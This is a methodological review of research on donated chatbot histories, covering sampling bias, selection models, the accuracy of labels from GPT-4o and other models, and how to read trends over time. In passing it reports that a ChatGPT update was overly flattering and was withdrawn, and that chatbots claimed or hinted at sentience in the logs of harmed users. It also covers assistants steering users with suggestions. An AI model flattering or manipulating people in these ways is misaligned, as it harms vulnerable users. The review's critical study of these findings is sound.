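Researchers also exclude some people on purpose. To donate to InVivoGPT, someone needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity on ChatGPT. A study of how people's use changes over time needs more than a handful of chats from each person, but this requirement leaves out people who tried ChatGPT, found it unhelpful or unsettling, and soon left.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella required only that people be active ChatGPT users. Their median donor had 60 conversations, and a quarter of the donors had 15 or fewer. More than half would not have used ChatGPT enough to qualify for InVivoGPT. The two samples also come from different countries, so the results could differ because of either the usage requirement or the country.

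Cheng and colleagues required donors to have more than 50 conversations and to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal or subjective questions. Their sample can show how such people use AI for these questions, but not how common this use is among users in general.

### How selection changes a result

Suppose researchers invite 300 heavy users and 700 light users to donate. Half of the heavy users and 20% of the light users treat the assistant as a companion. Heavy users are more interested in the study, so 20% of them donate, compared with 8% of light users.

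| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Companion users among those invited | 150 | 140 | 290 (29%) |
| Donors | 60 | 56 | 116 |
| Companion users among donors, on average | 30 | 11.2 | 41.2 (35.5%) |

Companion use is 29% among the people invited but 35.5% among the donors, even though every conversation in the packages is genuine. A larger study with the same donation rates would produce the same overestimate, with a narrower confidence interval.

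Researchers who know how many heavy and light users they invited can correct this by weighting. Each heavy user who donated counts as five invited people (300 ÷ 60), and each light user as 12.5 (700 ÷ 56). The weighted number of companion users is 30 × 5 + 11.2 × 12.5 = 290 of the 1,000 people invited, which is the correct 29%.

The correction works because, in this example, companion users are just as likely to donate as other people with the same level of use. Suppose instead that companion users are embarrassed about their chats and only half as likely to donate, while the numbers of heavy and light donors stay the same. Companion users then make up a third of the heavy donors and a ninth of the light ones. The unweighted estimate is 22.6%, and weighting lowers it to 17.8%, further from the truth. The researchers would not notice the error, because the weighted sample has the right mix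 of heavy and light users.

If researchers ask everyone about companion use before inviting them to donate, they can check whether companion users drop out more often than others.

### Who donated their Character.AI chats?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did almost exactly this in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which covers the same survey of Character.AI users as *The Rise of AI Companions*. They recruited Americans on Prolific who had used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible and 1,131 completed the survey. Only 237 of those who completed it (21%) donated chats, although the researchers paid $20 for the chats and $4 for the survey.

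Donors installed a Chrome extension that exported their conversations on their own computer. They chose which conversations to share and could review and redact the file before uploading it. Zhang and colleagues then summarised each session with a model on their own server and had GPT-4o classify the summaries, so this step didn't require giving GPT-4o the full chats. Having to install an extension probably skewed the sample towards people who are comfortable with computers, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

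The survey measured well-being with six questions on topics such as loneliness and life satisfaction. It also asked how intensely people used chatbots, how much they disclosed to them, and what they mainly used them for. Because everyone answered these questions, the researchers could estimate how each characteristic was related to donating, holding the others constant. The table shows the main results, with a positive number meaning people with more of the characteristic were more likely to donate.

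| Characteristic | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Longer use of chatbots | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Being single | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.72 |
| More self-disclosure | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| More intense use | −0.57 | −0.75 to −0.38 |
| Higher well-being | −0.19 | −0.32 to −0.07 |
| Companionship as main use | −0.02 | −0.51 to 0.44 |

The odds of donating were about 1.5 times as high for single people as for others. According to the paper's text, donors used chatbots more intensely than non-donors, but the table it cites shows the opposite, so one of them is probably a mistake. If the table is right, researchers who assumed that heavy users were overrepresented would correct the sample in the wrong direction.

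The last row is only weakly reassuring. People who mainly wanted companionship seem about as likely to donate as everyone else, but their odds of donating could have been anywhere from 40% lower to 55% higher. Only 11.8% of the people surveyed chose companionship as their main use, too few for a precise estimate.

In the full survey, these people reported lower well-being than other users. Chat donors with a larger share of companion-like sessions also had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues can't tell which causes which because they measured usage and well-being at the same time.

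### Can statistics repair the sample?

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for who had donated by using a Heckman selection model, which combines two equations. The first uses information about everyone in the survey to predict who donates. The second models well-being among the donors, taking into account how likely each was to donate.

Unexpected donors can reveal something about the people who are missing. Suppose the first equation predicts that someone is very unlikely to donate, but they do it anyway. Something the researchers didn't measure, such as loneliness, may have led them to donate. If such donors also have lower well-being than their other characteristics would suggest, this is evidence that unmeasured reasons for donating are connected to well-being, and the model adjusts the results for this.

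The method can therefore correct for unmeasured causes, which weighting can't do, but it needs strong assumptions. The first equation must describe the decision to donate correctly, and the unmeasured influences on donating and on well-being must jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Ideally, the first equation also includes a variable that affects whether people donate but doesn't directly affect their well-being. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution, which the researchers can't fully check.

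Zhang and colleagues' model falls short of this ideal. Its first equation includes only how long people had used chatbots and their gender, age and relationship status. It leaves out self-disclosure and intensity, although both were strongly related to donating. The main equation for well-being includes every variable from the first equation, so none of them affects only donation.

The results also suggest that the model based on donated chats worked poorly. In the full survey, the estimated effect of being single on well-being was −0.47, with an interval from −0.62 to −0.31. In the donated-chat model, it was −0.24, with an interval from −0.97 to 0.48. That interval is nearly five times as wide, but the smaller number of donors alone would make it only a little over twice as wide.

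The findings on intensity of use are another reason for caution. In the full survey, people who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being (0.27, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.35). Among the donors, this relationship disappeared (−0.08, from −0.27 to 0.12). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The donors may differ from other users in a way the correction missed. The two models also measure companionship differently, which could have changed the result. The link between companionship and lower well-being is more credible because it also appears in the full survey, which didn't require a donation.

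Future studies could make the correction more reliable by randomly varying the payment. If half the participants are offered $10 for their chats and the other half $30, the offer should affect how many people donate but hardly affect their well-being. Researchers would then have the variable the Heckman model requires. They could also see directly whether people who donate only for the higher payment use chatbots differently from the rest.

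## What have studies of donated chat histories found, and how accurate are their measures?

By late 2026, researchers had published more than a dozen papers on donated chat histories, but several study the same donors, so when two papers agree, it matters whether they studied different people. The ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan appear in at least four papers, including *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), which adds the Google and YouTube histories of 212 Indian donors. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers 766 people, who are probably the same donors whom the team later asked for their Prolific records. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for emotional overreliance in 155 transcripts that 130 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI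 had given to an earlier project.

| Donors | Material | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ChatGPT users in the US and Europe (InVivoGPT) | 138,231 conversations | Karnam and colleagues |
| 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | 202,590 conversations | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
| 766 ChatGPT users in the US, UK and Canada | 187,093 conversations | Sehgal and colleagues |
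| 2,626 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini | 1.1 million prompts | *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* |
| 52 Americans who ask ChatGPT or Claude personal questions | 140,834 messages | Cheng and colleagues |
| 36 American undergraduates | 10,536 messages | Ammari and colleagues |
| 19 people who reported psychological harm | 391,562 messages | Moore and colleagues |

### More topics, and more personal ones

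*Bowling with ChatGPT* has the most detailed results on how people's use changes. Its InVivoGPT dataset contains about 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026, but the analysis covers only January 2023 to October 2025 because too few donors were active in the other months. OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the labelling. It described the topic of each conversation, software grouped the descriptions into 99 clusters, and two researchers merged these into 40 topics.

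Health was the most common topic (10.1% of conversations), followed by finance (9.4%), roleplay (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). Conversations on GPT-4o were a third more likely to be about health than those on the older GPT-3.5, and nearly three times as likely to be roleplay. Programming and job searches were each about half as common on GPT-4o.

Individual donors also spread their conversations over more topics as time went on. Karnam and colleagues measured this with the Shannon index, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a person's conversations on topic i. Someone who only asks about programming scores 0, and someone who divides their conversations equally among three topics scores about 1.1. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to between five and six.

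Part of this increase may reflect heavier use. Someone with three conversations in a month can't score above 1.1, while someone with ten can reach 2.3, even if their interests are the same. Karnam and colleagues don't describe a correction for this. A simple one would be to calculate the index from the same number of randomly chosen conversations for each donor in each month.

### Treating ChatGPT like a person

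Karnam and colleagues also measured how often donors treated ChatGPT as if it were human. They counted a message if it addressed ChatGPT as "you", included a polite word such as "please", used slang or filler words, or made a casual remark such as a greeting. By this measure, donors treated ChatGPT like a person in 22.5% of their messages, and the rate stayed between 20% and 30% throughout.

That figure is questionable. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged messages, or about 16% of all the donors' messages, contained a second-person pronoun, which is one of the signs the measure counts. "Can you shorten this?" would count, although it's an ordinary way to phrase a request and is weak evidence of what the writer thinks ChatGPT is. The measure may also depend on language. About a quarter of the donors lived in Italy or Spain, and Italian and Spanish speakers often leave out the pronoun because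 the verb already shows whom they are addressing.

ChatGPT's own language changed much more. The share of its messages with human-like features rose from about 30% to about 60%, with most of the increase after mid-2024. Over the whole period, about 31% of its messages used first-person pronouns or otherwise presented ChatGPT as a person, 17% expressed an inner state, as in "I am glad", and 4% tried to build a relationship, for example by sympathizing with the user's troubles. The reported trend combines these categories, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT became warmer or just said "I" more often. This matters because "I can't open that file" and "I'm so sorry you're going through this" probably affect people differently.

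### Companions, personal data and the "at least once" problem

GPT-4o also sorted each turn by the role the user gave ChatGPT. ChatGPT was an advisor in 47.6% of turns, an assistant that carried out instructions in 38.1%, and a companion in 14.2%. Companion turns were much more common in voice conversations (35.2%) than in others (13.7%). Roleplay made up 43.3% of companion use and mental health 24.3%, so the category includes people playing a fantasy game as well as those looking for comfort.

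The paper found that the share of donors who used ChatGPT as a companion for at least one turn in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Over the same period, companion turns rose from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average donor's turns, a relative increase of 60% but still a small share of their use.

The two measures differ because an "at least once" measure rises with the amount of use. If each turn independently has probability p of being a companion turn, the chance of at least one in n turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per turn, someone with 50 turns a month has a 40% chance of being counted, and someone with 120 turns has a 70% chance. InVivoGPT's donors averaged about 117 turns a month over their whole histories, so these amounts of use are realistic. The share of people counted could therefore rise from 40% to 70% just because they used ChatGPT more, even if the rate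 of companion turns stayed at 1%.

The same caution applies to personal data. The share of donors who disclosed any in a given month rose from between 60% and 70% to over 90%. Karnam and colleagues think the rise may show deepening trust. It might, but this measure counts a person who mentions their city once a month the same as one who describes their marriage every evening. The kinds of personal data they disclosed also became more varied, but the diversity index used to measure this tends to rise when people write more. Overall, 22% of turns contained personal data, with a higher rate when ChatGPT was a companion (over 35%) than when it was an advisor or assistant (18% to 20%).

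Sehgal and colleagues report both how many Prolific workers ever used ChatGPT on a study and how often they used it. Most had used it at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions, and 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions. The "at least once" figure is also more sensitive to labelling mistakes. The average worker made almost 1,750 submissions, so if the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would flag about 83% of workers who never used ChatGPT on a study. The actual risk is smaller because the software only examined submissions that overlapped in time with a ChatGPT exchange. Still, the share of submissions that ChatGPT contributed to is much more reliable than the share of workers who ever used it.

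### Do people follow ChatGPT's suggestions?

ChatGPT often ends a reply with a question or an offer, such as "Would you like a shopping list for this recipe?" Karnam and colleagues call this steering, and count it as successful if the user accepts the offer or supplies the information ChatGPT asked for. Users did so in 18.3% of turns and ignored or rejected a suggestion in 24.6%. ChatGPT made no suggestion in the remaining 57.1%.

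Some of this is steering only in a weak sense. If ChatGPT responds to a request for a laptop recommendation by asking about the user's budget, and the user replies "500 euros", the turn counts as a success for ChatGPT, even though the user is still pursuing their own goal. The measure would be more informative if it separated requests for necessary details from proposals to do something new.

The paper reports that followed suggestions increased from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o, but it's inconsistent about what these percentages measure. The introduction and results describe them as the share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion, while the graph's caption describes them as the average share of turns per donor. The overall rates fit the first description better. A suggestion was followed in 30.1% of conversations, which is roughly midway between 11%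 and 50%. The overall rate for turns was 18.3%, which would be harder to reconcile with an increase to almost 50%.

Even the first reading, that almost half of all conversations contained a followed suggestion, conflicts with other figures in the text. The text also says that conversations without any suggestion remained the majority throughout. Together, these claims leave almost no conversations in which the user rejected every suggestion, yet such conversations made up 30.2% of the total. The increase is probably real, since the share of donors with at least one followed suggestion in a month also rose, but anyone citing the 50% would first need to recalculate it from the data.

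If the figures do refer to conversations, they also measure whether something happened at least once, so longer conversations inflate them. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly labels 2% of turns as following a suggestion. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 11% of conversations with six turns and 45% of those with 30 turns, even if no user follows a suggestion. Conversations would have to become five times as long for this to explain the whole increase, which seems unlikely in a dataset that averages six turns per conversation, but smaller increases in length could explain part of it.

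### How often was GPT-4o right?

To check GPT-4o's labels, two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 50 conversations (262 turns in total), and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows how well the first two agreed and how often GPT-4o matched the final human label.

| Label | Agreement between people (κ) | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.71 | 70% |
| User treats ChatGPT as human | 0.85 | 82% |
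| ChatGPT presents itself as human | 0.97 | 83% |
| Role (advisor, assistant, companion) | 0.78 | 72% |
| Personal data | 0.88 | 79% |
| Steering | 0.83 | 75% |

Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

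The two columns use different scales, so their similarity doesn't support Karnam and colleagues' argument that people found the task almost as hard as GPT-4o did. Because κ is never higher than the plain rate of agreement, the researchers agreed on at least 97% of ChatGPT's messages when they judged whether it presented itself as human. People found that task easy, but GPT-4o got 17% of the messages wrong.

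A high κ also doesn't prove that a label measures the right thing. Two people can agree perfectly on whether a message contains "you" even if the word doesn't reveal how the writer sees ChatGPT.

The sample was also small. An accuracy of 70% on topics means 35 correct labels out of 50, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the model makes. Companion turns are so uncommon that a model that never identified one would still classify about 86% of turns correctly as companion or not. To interpret a trend, researchers need to know both how often the model misses companion turns and how often it mislabels other turns as companion turns, preferably for early and late conversations separately.

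### Correcting for labelling errors

The first of these rates is sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model finds. The second is specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Together they determine what researchers observe:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

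Karnam and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity, so the table applies the formula to the rise in followed suggestions under several assumed values.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 11% observed | True rate if 50% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.4% | 57% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.3% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0% | 57% |

The later rate barely depends on the assumptions, but the earlier one could be anything from zero to 8%, because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when a behaviour is rare. A small change in specificity turns a factor of four into a factor of 40, so the claim that the rate of followed suggestions "quadrupled" is fragile. In every row, though, followed suggestions became much more common.

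Error rates that stay constant shrink the measured difference between two periods. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the observed rise of 39 points corresponds to a true rise of 56. Error rates that change over time are a more serious problem because they can create a trend where none exists. This could well happen when the conversations come from several generations of models that write in different styles, and when users also change how they write.

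### Do other donors show the same changes?

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella published separate error rates, which makes their results easier to judge. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label each conversation by its purpose, and one of them labelled 194 conversations by hand to check the model's labels. The two sets of labels agreed well (κ = 0.82). Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work.

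Software also identified topics from the text, separately for each country. Health was the largest topic in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. Current affairs came second in Nigeria, and self-reflection was among the top five only in Brazil. These differences partly reflect who donated, since the Brazilian donors were older on average and more often women. Most differences by age and gender within each country were too uncertain to rely on. Of the 21 that initially looked significant, only four remained so after correcting for the number of comparisons.

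The main change the researchers found over time was a rise in "expressing", their term for sharing emotions, statements or reflections rather than asking for information or having ChatGPT do a task. They compared the first three active months of 449 donors with their last three, typically 20 months later. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points (confidence interval 12.0 to 15.3), and it rose for 81% of the donors. Because they compared each person with their earlier self, the arrival of new users can't explain the change.

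The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the donors but not labeling errors. GPT-5-mini flagged 78% of the conversations that the human reader considered expressive, but the reader agreed with only 35% of its flags. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore call their figures a noisy upper bound.

The true size of the 13.7-point increase depends on how the model's error rates changed over time. If 35% of the additional labels were correct and the model always missed 22% of real cases, the true increase was 13.7 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78, or about 6 points. If instead the specificity was constant at 96%, the true increase was 13.7 ÷ (0.78 + 0.96 − 1), or about 18.5 points. A specificity this high would fit the early months, when the model flagged only a few percent of conversations, but it would also make most of the recent labels correct, which doesn't fit the hand check. False alarms probably became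 more common, so the smaller figure seems more plausible. Labelling a few hundred early and a few hundred late conversations by hand would show how the error rates changed.

One of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that almost all of them also contained a request, which is a likely reason for more false alarms. In a typical example, a user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age difference was acceptable in India. People may be telling ChatGPT more about themselves when they want something, rather than using it as a diary.

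Cheng and colleagues found a related change among their 52 donors. They studied "oracle use", which means asking an assistant to judge or decide a personal matter, for example "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", rather than asking for perspectives or options and deciding for oneself. Among personal questions, the odds that a given donor's request was an oracle request rose by 40% a year, which would raise a share from 50% to 58% in a year. The number of oracle requests per person more than doubled each year, but so did the total number of messages, and oracle requests hardly changed as a share of all messages.

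All three statements are true, but oracle use as a share of personal questions best measures whether people became more willing to hand over their judgement, since it doesn't increase just because they chat more. Oracle use stayed flat as a share of all messages partly because donors asked the assistant to write fewer personal messages for them. Excluding writing requests, that share rose too.

The labels in this study are somewhat more trustworthy than those in InVivoGPT. Two people and Gemini 2.5 Pro each sorted 219 messages into nine categories. Gemini agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other (κ of at least 0.67). GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human labels slightly less well. One of the annotators then read another 100 messages that Gemini had marked as irrelevant and agreed with Gemini on 98 of them.

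Chats from three separate groups of donors, each labelled by a different model, show people bringing more personal matters to AI assistants over time. This agreement is better evidence than any single accuracy score, since the models are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes. However, all three groups consist mostly of people who do paid tasks online, and the agreement doesn't show why the change happened.

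### How students deal with ChatGPT's mistakes

In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied why students keep using ChatGPT. They sorted messages that 36 undergraduates sent between December 2022 and January 2024 into five broad categories, including information seeking and content generation, and tested which kinds predicted more use the following week.

An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor of continued use, ahead of every kind of completed task. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT admits a mistake and fixes it, and call this "repair gratification". Students were more likely to stop using ChatGPT when they revised their prompts, asked for clarification or expressed frustration.

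Students' workloads could also explain the result, although the idea is plausible. ChatGPT tends to apologise when a user corrects it, and a student who bothers to correct it may be working on a large assignment that will continue the next week. With only 36 students, a few busy ones could have a large influence on the result.

In their later paper, *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari and colleagues interpret the same logs more optimistically. They introduce the term "repair literacy" for the ability to notice an AI system's mistakes, work around them and recover. They describe five ways in which students used ChatGPT:

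- as a workhorse for academic tasks
- as a system whose errors they had to find and fix
- as something like a person, often for emotional support
- as a mirror for their own thinking
- as a source whose reliability they were testing

Two researchers first coded 1,882 messages by hand, and GPT-4o then labelled the rest. Checks of 100 messages per category gave κ values from 0.75 to 0.91. These scores are good, but they apply only to the broad categories. They don't validate the five uses, which the researchers derived by reading samples. GPT-4o also had to choose one label per message, which is awkward when a message both complains about an error and asks a new question.

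The first paper interprets a student's repeated rephrasing of a prompt as a sign of strain and that the student may soon give up, while the second interprets similar behaviour as developing a skill. Each interpretation may be right for some students, but researchers can't tell which students from the messages alone. To show that students are learning, researchers could check whether they need fewer attempts to fix similar mistakes later in the year, or give them a separate test.

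### Replies that are hard to understand

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* also treats repetition as a sign of trouble. It analyses roughly 43,000 conversations about finance and 41,000 about health from July to October 2025, nearly all of them with ChatGPT. The researchers looked for users who repeated or rephrased a request, and for users who asked for clarification after apparently misunderstanding a reply.

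When replies were short, a more varied vocabulary went with less repeated prompting. This advantage shrank as replies got longer, in both finance and health, so no simple rule such as "shorter is better" fit the results. The researchers propose that a reply has a "complexity budget", so a long text with many different words may be too much for readers who could cope with either feature alone. People also had more trouble when trying to learn something than when looking up a simple fact.

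Finding the same pattern in two subjects makes a fluke less likely, but the signs of difficulty are indirect. A user may repeat a request because the reply was wrong or too bland, not because it was confusing. Software that ignores the branches in a ChatGPT file could also mistake a corrected typo for a repeated question. Someone who doesn't understand a reply and closes the app leaves no sign of difficulty. The researchers call their measures indicators of difficulty, not measurements of mental effort. A short comprehension quiz for a small group of donors would show how accurate the indicators are.

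### Depression and delusions

The study of depression by Sehgal and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it measured depression with a questionnaire, and some of its other measures need no labelling model. The donors completed the PHQ-8, a standard eight-question survey of symptoms in the past two weeks, and 195 of the 766 scored at or above the threshold for moderate depression. Those 195 donors had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. They also used more first-person pronouns, about 31 per 1,000 words compared with 25.

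Labels from GPT-4o-mini suggest larger relative differences. Mental health was the topic of 5.7% of conversations in the group with more symptoms and 3.1% in the other, and loneliness came up in 2.2% and 0.8%. ChatGPT recommended professional help about equally often in both groups' health conversations (16.9% and 16.0%). Sehgal and colleagues say they did not validate these labels, which they call exploratory. By the formula above, a false-alarm rate of 1% would by itself produce more loneliness labels than the 0.8% found in the second group, so the true rates could be quite different. Labeling errors could less easily explain the difference between the groups, unless the model made different errors with each group. That could happen if depressed people write in a way that makes the model more likely to label their conversations as being about loneliness.

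Group differences like these aren't enough to diagnose an individual. The best model the team trained on the donors' language scored 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one donor with more symptoms and one with fewer, it would pick the one with more symptoms 59% of the time. It missed about half of the donors above the threshold, and only a third of those it flagged were above it. The researchers conclude that the model is too weak to justify screening people through their private chats.

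Moore and colleagues studied much more severe cases. They used Gemini to detect 28 kinds of statement in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. It flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. The participants were chosen because they reported harm, so these numbers can't show how common such conversations are.

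In a check of 560 labels, Gemini matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Its κ of 0.57 was close to the 0.61 among the raters. Half of the sample came from messages that Gemini had flagged, so its accuracy across all the logs could differ.

For the most sensitive categories, two researchers read every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that Gemini had flagged as suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent thoughts. If users wrote about half of the messages, Gemini wrongly flagged only about 0.03% of user messages as violent thoughts, but those 51 mistakes were more than a third of its flags for violence. When statements are this rare, even excellent specificity isn't enough, and someone has to read the flagged messages. The researchers used only the confirmed messages in their analysis. They couldn't recover cases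 that Gemini had missed, such as a suicidal thought expressed through a euphemism.

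## Can a chat history show what an assistant did to its user?

When donated chats change over time, the assistant may have changed, users may have begun to treat it differently, or something in their lives may have changed. A chat history is direct evidence of the first two but only indirect evidence of changes in users' lives.

In InVivoGPT, the dataset of 300 ChatGPT histories, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like features roughly doubled, while users treated it as human about as often as before. This is a trend in what users were exposed to. Karnam and colleagues attribute it to the model, which seems right. Human-like language was about equally common across topics, so the growing interest in health can't explain the increase. Growth in companion use can't explain it either, because it would have added only about two percentage points even if every companion reply was human-like,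 compared with 30% of other replies.

Karnam and colleagues also suggest that human-like language may gradually draw people into more social ways of using ChatGPT, but the evidence for this is weaker. Users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns when ChatGPT's language was human-like and in 20% when it wasn't. Within a turn, the user's disclosure comes before ChatGPT's reply, so this difference doesn't show that a warm tone gets people to open up. ChatGPT may say "I'm so sorry" more often to people who have just described a problem. A better test would be whether people disclose more in the message after a human-like reply than after a plainer reply on the same topic.

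### Rival explanations

Suppose the share of companion chats in a group of donated histories doubles within a year. At least five things could have caused this.

| What changed | How it could raise companion use | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A new version replies more warmly | Compare users who got the new version at different times |
| A feature | Voice mode makes casual chat easier | Analyse voice and text separately |
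| Experience | Users discover what the assistant can do | Compare new and long-standing users in the same month |
| Outside events | A breakup leaves someone lonely | Ask about major events in a survey |
| Who is active | New users want a companion more often | Compare each person with their earlier self |

More data doesn't solve the problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed around 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Signs of emotional engagement, such as seeking support or using pet names, stayed level or declined for most of them but increased for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in these users' lives caused the increase.

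### When the average changes but nobody does

Suppose 100 people use an assistant in 2023, and 40 of them treat it as a companion. In 2024 another 200 people join, and 140 of them (70%) treat it as a companion. Now 180 of the 300 users do, so companion use has risen from 40% to 60% although nobody has changed their habits.

Comparing people with their earlier selves removes this error. The 100 early users show no change, and the 200 newcomers drop out of the comparison because they have no earlier record. With data from many months, researchers can do the same using a fixed-effects model:

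yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is person i's companion use in month t, αᵢ is that person's usual level, γₜ is the change people share that month, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains. In the example, the newcomers' higher level goes into αᵢ, so γₜ stays flat.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found a very similar pattern among about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Across all users, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the trend came from new users who had different habits from the start, rather than from individuals learning to use the assistant for harder work. Individuals' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, for example, while the changes across the whole population were about three times as large.

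*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a platform for rated competitions. The study compared 1,712 users before and after ChatGPT's release and found no shift towards the practice style typical of the AI era. That style came mainly from people who joined later.

An average can also hide a change that did happen. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) studied seven years of posts on the discussion site Reddit. The average comment became shorter over time, but among people who had joined in the same year, comments became longer after an initial drop. Newer members wrote shorter comments, and their numbers kept growing.

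People who leave can also distort a trend. On Reddit, less active members left early, which largely explains why longer-standing members seemed to post more. Donated histories have a similar problem, because a study that recruits in 2025 will rarely reach someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2023. The early months of the data therefore mostly describe people who kept using it.

Karnam and colleagues calculated each month's figures from whichever donors were active that month and report no within-person comparison, so a changing mix of people could explain part of their trends. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a rise in expressive conversations within the same donors, which a changing mix of people can't explain.

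### Is it the year or the experience?

A within-person comparison can't separate growing experience from everything else that happens over time, because each calendar month also adds a month of use. Comparing people who started at different times helps only if they would otherwise have behaved alike.

Imagine that researchers measure companion use in two groups of donors:

| Started using the assistant | January 2024 | January 2025 |
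|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 10% | 15% |
| January 2024 | 10% | 15% |

Two explanations fit the table exactly. The first is that companion use rises by five points each calendar year for everyone, perhaps because the models are becoming warmer, and experience has no effect. The second is that each year of experience adds five points, the calendar year has no effect, and people who joined in 2024 started five points higher than those who joined in 2023.

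The calendar date always equals a user's start date plus their length of use, so researchers cannot estimate separate straight-line trends for all three without an assumption, for instance that people who joined in different years were alike at the start. Data from more donors would not remove the need for such an assumption.

Sudden changes are easier to interpret. Experience accumulates gradually, so if companion use jumps in the same week for people who joined in 2023, 2024 and 2025, experience is an unlikely cause.

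### Before and after a new model

An interrupted time series compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend would have predicted. A simple version is

y = a + bt + cP + dP(t − T)

where t is the week, T is the week of the release, and P is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The slope b is the old trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) uses this approach to study the programming forum Stack Overflow around the launch of ChatGPT. Users' posts immediately became slightly more similar to AI text, but the weekly trend in similarity did not change.

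Suppose companion use is at 10% when a new model comes out and has been rising by 0.2 percentage points a week. If that trend continued, it would reach 12% ten weeks later, but it reaches 15%, three points above the trend. The new model may have caused this, or people may have been lonelier over Christmas. If users of another assistant, which had no update, are two points above their own trend in the same weeks, the new model probably accounts for only one of the three points. This calculation assumes that both groups would have departed from their trends by the same amount without the update.

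Good comparison groups are hard to find because providers often switch most of their users to a new model within days. Donors who use Claude or Gemini could serve as a comparison group, but they may differ from ChatGPT users, and their assistants change too. Karnam and colleagues have no unaffected group, so they can't show that GPT-4o caused the changes that followed its release.

"After GPT-4o" also covers a long period. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. The model's own behaviour changed during that time, as OpenAI released the overly flattering update of April 2025 and then withdrew it.

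The end of that period, in August 2025, looks more promising because users had no say in the switch when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model. But a change in their chats might be a reaction to losing GPT-4o rather than to GPT-5's style. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes people complaining that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had built with GPT-4o. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o after protests. From then on, differences between the people who went back to it and those who stayed on GPT-5 would mostly reflect who chose each model, not what the models did to them.

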